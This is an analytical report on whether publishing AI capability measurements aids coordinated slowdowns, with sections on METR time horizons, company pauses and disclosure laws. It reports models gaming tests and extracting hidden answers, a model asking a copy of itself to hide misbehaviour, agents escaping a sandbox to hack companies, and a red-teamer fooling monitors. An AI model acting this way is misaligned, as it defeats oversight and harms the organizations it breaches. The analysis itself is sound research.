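The technology companies usually ended up racing. They emphasized safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at nearly the same time. Races also tended to split the players into national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. The race models leave out that danger because their losers can only cut corners or accept defeat.

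Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, but agreements to slow down were hard to sustain. Players often deceived one another and found it hard to trust each other even after signing an agreement. Cooperation usually happened only when a government imposed it, for instance by nationalizing companies or forming partnerships with them.

Players spied on each other widely, and the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Teams presumably stole secrets because they could not see everything their rivals had, but theft also let them learn about unannounced progress. If real developers spy on each other as much, keeping scores from the public would hide less from rivals than the race models assume, though it would still keep the information from people who have no spies.

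The exercise can't show whether seeing a rival's progress makes players more or less careful, because none of the study's research questions involves comparing games with different amounts of information. Its designers also set it up to resemble a race and raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players raced. The reports of broken trust are more informative, because they describe what went wrong after players tried to cooperate.

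### Which position the evidence favours

The critics are right that the leading companies are close, at least in the scores of their released models. The evidence that people cut corners because they are behind is much weaker. It depends on one borderline result from a game in which players who lost did not face the consequences of the risks they had taken.

There is better evidence that people respond to what their rivals do. This modestly supports putting verification first, since a laboratory that can see its rival being careful may be more willing to be careful too. But the same tendency could spread recklessness if a laboratory sees its rival racing. The simulations also support verification, because players who had agreed to slow down still had trouble trusting each other.

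None of these studies directly tests whether publishing capabilities helps or hurts. Researchers could test this with a game in which both players lose everything if either has a setback. Some pairs would see only the score, others only each other's choices, and others neither.

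## Whether the public measurements are accurate and early enough

Each player in the race experiment could see exactly how far the other had got. Laboratories and governments have only estimates of AI progress, and a wrong estimate can mislead all of them in the same way. An estimate may contain large errors, describe models that companies have already surpassed, or measure abilities that have little to do with loss of control.

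### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizons come from about 230 tasks. For most of them, METR takes the length of the task to be the geometric mean of the times in which people completed it. As METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modelling assumptions, it then assumes that a model's probability of completing a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*].

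Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated *h* at 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If *β* is 0.6, the model would have an 82 percent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 30 percent chance for a 48-hour task, and its 80 percent horizon would be about 70 minutes.

To estimate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it completes. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in March it still had none longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for the model's *h* ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR now warns that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable.

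Near this ceiling, small choices have large effects. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises its far end, so removing those failures lowered the horizon. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, the horizon fell to just over 7 hours, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

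Cheating caused a bigger problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or broke a task's rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
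|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This is a sensible guess, but someone who uses the trend to interpret a new measurement can't then use that measurement to check the trend. METR's usual rule also counts finding a way around the limits of a test environment as failure, even though that skill could help a system escape human control.

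The growth rate is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in those times could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. If horizons double every four months, an error of that size could cause rivals who had agreed to stop at a certain horizon to stop almost five months too early or too late.

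Even a steady doubling time doesn't mean that ability is growing steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues more broadly that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR accepts much of the point about realism. Its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can mark them, and it has found that AI agents do worse on messier work.

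In November, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to address the ceiling, which should make the time horizons of the strongest models easier to estimate. They also added judgement tasks to address the lack of messy work. Newsroom America reports that progress on tasks a computer can mark is still exponential. But METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon doesn't capture these weaknesses in judgement.

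### Models that recognise a test

A model that detects a test may hide what it can do, as in the experiments where models scored lower to avoid restrictions. It may also behave better than usual. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 20 percent of real situations, but never when it detects a test, and it detects nine tests out of ten. Testers will see it break the rules in 2 percent of tests. They will get the same result from a model that can't detect tests and breaks its rules in 2 percent of all situations, although that model breaks them only a tenth as often in real use.

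METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that people had caught this behavior. It would worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing a model before release can't rule that out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

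The Hugging Face incident prompted OpenAI to design a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that had learned to recognise such tests could also score zero.

Testers can partly check whether a measurement is accurate by reading what a model writes as it works through a problem. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the most advanced models at four companies still relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. This check will become less reliable if training rewards models for keeping suspicious thoughts out of their written reasoning. OpenAI told METR that it avoids such training.

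### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Most public scores describe models that companies have already released. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to stop.

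The assessment covered the four weeks to 16 March, and METR published it on 19 May. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, so the finding may already have been going out of date. Still, the public had probably not missed a large jump in capability. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), an automated summary, reports that METR found none of the internal models to be significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models by the publication date.

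By autumn, the gap at Anthropic was wider. The company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes all three as better than any model the public had seen. When METR published its findings on 5 November, the oldest of them had been complete for at least three months. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as a year before, a three-month gap represented as much unseen progress as a six-month gap would have then.

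News of the acceleration itself came even later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared about 13 months after the pace seems to have changed. From October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that one model, Claude Mythos, came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-time jump. Allowing for that jump, the rate was about 1.4 times the earlier one. As Rodriguez points out, METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement.

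Some delay would remain even if companies released every model immediately. A company that slowed to half the usual pace of 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index would fall only about 0.6 points behind the trend in the first month. The measured gap between two models can differ by more than 1.5 points between editions of the table, so rivals who relied on these scores would need at least two or three months to distinguish a slowdown from noise. This delay adds to the monitoring lag, which in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* helps determine whether joint pacing can last.

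According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the company's redactions make METR's autumn findings harder to check.

The spring assessment had its own weaknesses. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and METR would not have told the public. A company with an alarming result would have had the strongest reason to withdraw. METR admits that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Critics who fear that rankings make a race more dangerous have reason to welcome that choice, since the assessment informed the public about the danger without showing which company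 was ahead.

### What the measures of automated research show

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August, according to the company's index. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role, so the index could rise because a newer model rated Claude's role higher for the same work.

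Even a correct index would be a poor measure of speed. Suppose Claude completed its 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest no faster than before. The work would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. But Claude can also help people with the work they lead, which the index leaves out. Anthropic told METR that most of the acceleration came from such help.

Anthropic had set a doubling in the pace of progress as its deadline for having stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development. In the public version of its August risk report, the company said that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the company was less confident in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

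METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a November stock-market filing that it had now crossed the threshold. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The danger at 1.97 is practically the same as at 2, but the company could truthfully report 1.97 as below the threshold. When a threshold depends on such an uncertain estimate, the company has a choice about when to declare that it has been reached.

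Asking researchers how much AI helps them is no better. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports, while METR estimated that the company's pace had increased by a factor of about two. Researchers may overestimate the help they get, or they may finish some parts of their work much faster while other parts still hold them up.

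OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how well agents did on tasks from the company's own research. The estimated share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

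In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that such data discredit forecasts made by extending METR's trend. He finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts imply. When METR's formula is fitted to OpenAI's published percentages, this 80 percent horizon also grows slowly, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 minutes in October. But the 50 percent horizon grows from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. These figures are rough, especially those at 80 percent, which fall far outside the range of OpenAI's data. They suggest that Naam is right about how much real work agents can do reliably, but that the length of tasks agents can do half the time has grown nearly as fast as METR's trend.

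### Which measure would warn of loss of control

Whether reliability matters for loss of control depends on how closely people monitor the system. Suppose a system needs ten steps to escape. If it succeeds at each with probability 0.5, it completes all ten about once in a thousand attempts. If the probability is 0.9, it does so 35 percent of the time. If people notice the first failure and shut the system down, only a reliable system poses much of a threat. If nobody notices failures, a system that succeeds half the time at each step can keep trying, and has a 62 percent chance of escaping within a thousand attempts.

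A useful warning would therefore compare what AI agents can do with how well their developers can detect and stop them. METR's spring assessment is the closest public example. METR found that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. When progress was easy to check, they could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. The growth of a time horizon based on software tasks may not reflect whether agents are overcoming those weaknesses.

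In the same assessment, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played an AI agent trying to evade the company's monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. An AI agent that plans in writing leaves such notes, so this attack would be very hard for current models.

METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, about nine months after the first. Time horizons that double every four months grow almost fivefold in that time. Measures that need fewer resources could show when to reassess. Time horizons are useful here because a system that can't carry out long tasks is unlikely to sustain an escape. In June, METR still thought that AI systems' limited capabilities did more than their alignment to prevent catastrophic loss of control. As systems become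 capable enough to weaken that limit, capability scores will give less warning.

Some measures are better suited to showing how fast a company is progressing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published the perplexity of its models in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text, and proposed it as a measure for pacing. Perplexity falls as a model's predictions improve. It could reveal a slowdown in pretraining, but a company could keep improving its models through later stages of training, and perplexity would give little indication of whether they were dangerous.

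### When a public figure gets too much weight

An estimate that everyone can see may influence people more than its accuracy justifies. *Social Value of Public Information* (Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, 2002) models people who want their actions to fit the facts and also to match what others do. Each person has a private estimate of the facts, and everyone sees the same public one. The public estimate also helps people predict what others will do, so they rely on it more than they would if they cared only about the facts.

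Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be the strength of the wish to match others, and measure precision as 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. If the public estimate has precision *a* and each private one has precision *b*, people give the public estimate a weight of

*a* / [*a* + (1 − *r*)*b*].

With equal precision and *r* at 0.5, the weight on the public estimate is 2/3. Someone who cared only about the facts would use 1/2. Suppose laboratories base their plans on how many months away a dangerous capability is, and the published estimate is six months too late. Their plans will then be four months too late, instead of the three months that a weight of 1/2 would give. Errors in private estimates tend to cancel across laboratories, but an error in the published estimate pushes all their plans in the same direction.

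If people strongly want to match each other's actions, a poor public estimate can be worse than none. The table shows the average squared error in people's actions when *r* is 0.75 and private estimates have a precision of 1.

| Precision of the public estimate | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No public estimate | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.68 |

Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model mostly favours openness. Making a public estimate slightly more precise does harm only if private estimates are more than eight times as precise as the public one, and never if *r* is 0.5 or less. However, publishing an estimate can be worse than publishing none even when making it more precise would help, as the table shows for precisions between 1/8 and 1/2. A public estimate at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none.

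Eight times the precision means that the typical private error is about a third as large as the public one. A laboratory could easily have that advantage when it judges its own unreleased models, given that METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 to over 270 hours. Its advantage is much smaller when it judges rivals' models, and governments and the public have hardly any private information to neglect.

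Morris and Shin also assume that the benefits of matching others' actions cancel out across society, so only accuracy counts. But if two laboratories both slow down and avoid a disaster, everyone gains from the match itself. The model leaves out this gain, which is the main reason supporters of shared tracking want the figures published.

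## What disclosures did to the pace of development in 2026

Shared evidence of danger did not bring about a lasting, coordinated slowdown in AI development in the second half of 2026. Between July and November, AI companies admitted that their systems had broken into other organizations' computers, more than a thousand of their employees asked for a way to slow the whole industry, and the heads of the largest laboratories endorsed a slower pace. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, but only briefly, and other development continued in the meantime. Neither the American nor the Chinese government agreed to slow anything.

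### The breach and the first pauses

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that intruders had broken into its systems. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that the intruders were probably its own AI agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing, and it disclosed this the next day. Axios reports that the agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on the test. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

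By the end of July, Altman had said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had moved resources to safety work.

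OpenAI's admission probably prompted other companies to disclose similar incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists these disclosures by date. Anthropic searched 141,000 of its own test runs and said on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organizations. On 5 August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had broken into another company during a misconfigured test. Google said on 18 September that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

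The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in the last week of July. It called for the "option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026) but committed nobody to slowing down. The signatories said competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. On 4 June, almost seven weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had already called for a coordinated way to pause, so the breach did not create the demand, though it may have brought in signatures.

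For a few weeks, the industry appeared to slow. On 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared it to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the laboratories had no formal agreement to slow down. OpenAI began releasing Astra 15 days later. Within another week, it had announced that its systems could do the work of a research intern and that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had produced a proof of one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

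### The September essay and the replies

On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. One was that progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

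Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he believed an extra year or two of work on existing models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed embedded evaluators (independent assessors working inside each company), then limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, which built on work begun before the essay. METR had been interviewing Anthropic staff since August.

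*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would take embedded evaluators too. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan.

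The replies made it close to common knowledge that the leaders wanted to slow down. That should help in an assurance game, where each company is willing to slow if it expects the others to, but it does not settle when each company will slow or by how much. The executives named no date, limit on computing power or test result that would require them to act, so their agreement contained no focal point for coordination.

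### An eleven-day pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped using them internally for work with tools. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to the company's account, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, though OpenAI found no trivial way for them to do this undetected. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping.

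The public learned of the pause when it was roughly half over, and OpenAI did not announce that it had ended until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For three weeks, twice the length of the pause, a rival that relied on public statements could have believed OpenAI was still paused when it was training at full strength.

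The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

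In late September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after its researchers raised safety concerns and the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests. This delayed a product, the kind of restraint Musk had described. It protected the public from a model that might misbehave, but it also widened the gap between the models OpenAI had and those outsiders could test. A wider gap makes cheating on a joint slowdown more attractive, so a company that withholds models while continuing its research can make coordination harder.

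### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of the dozens it had already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued and would make up some of the lost time. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

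Amodei said no actual or suspected incident had led to the decision, which makes it the year's best example of a company slowing down before something went wrong. It is much weaker evidence that public information produced the restraint, because the company was acting on what it knew about its own safeguards. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their strongest internal models, which outsiders could not see, were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

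Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called a full stop to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also conceded that although Anthropic tries to lead so that others will copy its safety practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the harm of this strategy outweighs the benefit. He argued that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety, and that by Amodei's own account it could encourage good practice from second place.

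### How much the pauses slowed

| What the company slowed | Its stated reason | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: some reinforcement learning, August | Agents escaped a test environment | Two weeks |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments, August | Better security and alignment | Several weeks |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its strongest models, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days |
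| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model exceeded its authority in tests | Not given |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, November | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's two pauses of known length add up to 25 days. At the usual pace of progress, a complete stop of that length would hold Epoch AI's index back by roughly one point, too little to distinguish from noise. A complete stop of six weeks would hold it back by 1.7 points, which is hardly easier to detect, and Anthropic's stop was only partial.

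The delay also looks small compared with the acceleration that METR measured. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and then continued at 1.9 times its earlier rate, it would be back on the old trend less than seven weeks after resuming. Anthropic also finished training its three unreleased models during the months of warnings.

The pauses still had some value. OpenAI used its 11 days to find and repair escape routes, and a short delay is enough when a company knows what it has to fix. Aligning much stronger systems is an unsolved problem that probably needs the year or two Amodei asked for, and no company paused for nearly that long.

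### Washington and Beijing

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this jolted the US administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry, and by August the White House had a plan to vet frontier models before their wide release. But the administration did not want companies to slow development. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, according to Axios.

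After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese reaction was also hostile. The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and keep an American monopoly. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* shows some basis for this reading, explaining that Amodei insists a slowdown must not let China overtake and supports limits on its access to advanced chips.

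Later in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. Before the next summit, Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

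Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports a speech in which Trump admitted that AI had "some bad elements" but said the United States would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain it. The two presidents agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that Bessent wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the Trump administration had tightened its controls on the chips that Chinese companies can buy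 or rent abroad.

The dialogue may help each government learn of the other's accidents sooner. It did not slow development in either country. Chip controls might slow China, but they would do so through coercion and give its leaders another reason to think that American talk of restraint is a cover for staying ahead.

It is unknown whether China would refuse to pause, because the United States never offered to pause with it. Even if China would refuse, that is a weaker argument against pausing than Bessent suggests. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up at most a quarter of that, so fear of China is a poor reason to reject pauses as short as those of 2026. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would use up the whole lead, so fear of China is a stronger objection to American companies taking that time on their own. The lead would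 shrink by less than the length of a pause if Chinese developers mostly learn from American ones, as the follower does in Gan's model of an agreement between two countries.

### When a rival's progress made others hurry

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google already had a capable chatbot but had been cautious about releasing it. In January 2023, the New York Times reported that Google planned to accept more risk when releasing AI and had set up a "green lane" to speed up reviews of whether its products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. It spent less time on precautions after seeing a rival move ahead, much as the race models predict.

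The Chinese company DeepSeek provoked a similar reaction in January 2025 with R1, a freely downloadable model that performed close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price. Altman called the competition invigorating and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", which is good evidence that the company meant to hurry. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, so the release date is poor evidence that OpenAI actually sped up.

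In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. About two weeks later, Altman declared a code red and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said that the extra resources had helped with the model but were not the reason it came out that week.

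In each case, the company could see a rival's product and might lose customers to it. It could tell without METR or Epoch AI that the rival had caught up, so ending public tracking would probably not have prevented the reaction. An AI company has to show a product to sell it, but it can keep an accident quiet, as Google did from May to September. People are therefore likely to learn more about accidents than about who is ahead from rules that require disclosure.

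### Scores, incidents and causes

In 2026, companies held back most quickly after incidents, and the company that stopped was usually the one that had the incident. OpenAI would have had good reason to close an escape route even if nobody else had heard of it. Its pauses therefore show that accidents can slow a company down, but not how much publicity added. Hugging Face's announcement may have helped OpenAI trace the attack to its own agents. Publicity may also have made the pause longer, or made OpenAI more willing to disclose it.

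The effect on other companies is a better test of what public information does, because they learned of the breach when everyone else did. Anthropic's search of its test records looks like such an effect, as does the second reason in Amodei's essay, but neither is a slowdown in development. Anthropic paused some training in August, but by then it had found incidents of its own.

Evidence of particular dangerous abilities had more influence than benchmark scores or published indexes, which no company gave as its reason for pausing. Mythos changed the administration's policy, and the possibility that Astra had reached a critical level of hacking skill led OpenAI to restrict work on it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had also used Mythos in June to argue for stronger laws. People learn more about what could go wrong from a finding that a model can break into widely used software than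 from an eight-point rise on a general index, which mostly shows who is ahead.

Incidents and capabilities are hard to separate completely. The breach itself demonstrated skill, and Amodei found it alarming because he also expected faster progress. If he had believed that progress was about to stall, the breach would have been little more than an argument for better security.

In the same months, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, elections were approaching, and federal investigators were looking at several companies. Any of these could also have made executives speak more cautiously. Companies choose which changes to announce. Announcing a pause makes a company look responsible, but a company that moves computing power into capability research has no reason to announce it. A history built from announcements will therefore overstate how often companies slowed down.

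### What a fair test would need

Researchers would need to know when each company learned a fact privately and when the public learned it. If a company slowed down between those dates, publication did not cause it. Researchers would also need a weekly record of how much computing power each company uses for capability research, including work on unreleased models, because press releases and benchmark scores are too slow and imprecise. Embedded evaluators could collect this record under a promise of confidentiality.

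The timing of publication would have to be independent of other events. An evaluator with a finished report could pick a publication week at random from the next two months, as long as the report contained nothing urgent. Some reports would describe only the danger, without naming companies, and others would give only the ranking. If the supporters of shared tracking are right, companies should reduce capability research after the reports on danger. If the critics are right, companies close behind the leader should increase it after the rankings. A company locked in by its contracts should hardly react to either kind of report.

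Even then, researchers would have few companies to study. Suppose the share of computing power that a company spends on capability research normally varies by about 5 percentage points from week to week, and a report lowers it by 2 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 98 observations from weeks that follow a report and 98 from other weeks. With five companies that behaved independently, this would take 39 weeks. If the companies all moved together, each week would provide only one independent observation, and the test would take nearly four years. An effect of 5 points would take between 7 and 32 weeks to detect. The test could therefore find a large effect within a year, but it might not detect a small one until long after the companies had to decide whether to slow down.

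## Governance options: who is told what, and what must follow

Governments and companies will have to choose rules before anyone has run such a test. The options differ in which facts they release (how near the danger is, who is ahead, whether a rival has slowed, how systems are built) and who receives them, and only some options require anyone to act. The last two rows of the table are proposals for agreements led by the United States and China.

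| Option | Main information released | Who learns it | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reporting | How near the danger is, and often who is ahead | Everyone | Nothing, unless the developer's own policy requires it |
| Confidential reporting | Dangers and incidents inside companies | A government | Nothing automatic |
| Early sharing of precursor abilities | How soon a danger may arrive | A few trusted bodies | Defensive preparation |
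| Embedded evaluators | All four kinds | The evaluators, and the public in part | Nothing, unless they have the power to stop work |
| Disclosure of governance | Who can stop a project | Everyone | Nothing at first |
| Coordinated pausing | That a model has failed a danger test | Other developers | A pause in similar work |
| Plan A | All four kinds | Both governments, and to a large extent the public | Limits on development, then a five-year pause |
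| Draft treaty | Whether anyone is breaking the ban | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | No large training runs |

### What the disclosure laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

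The law also requires large developers to regularly send the same office a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement is the main way the law covers unreleased systems. The state keeps the summaries confidential, so rivals learn nothing from them.

Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under a separate category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

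New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will, which can be well before release. But the Act's other duties, such as testing the model and reporting serious incidents, apply to models on the European market, so a model that a company keeps for its own research can fall outside them.

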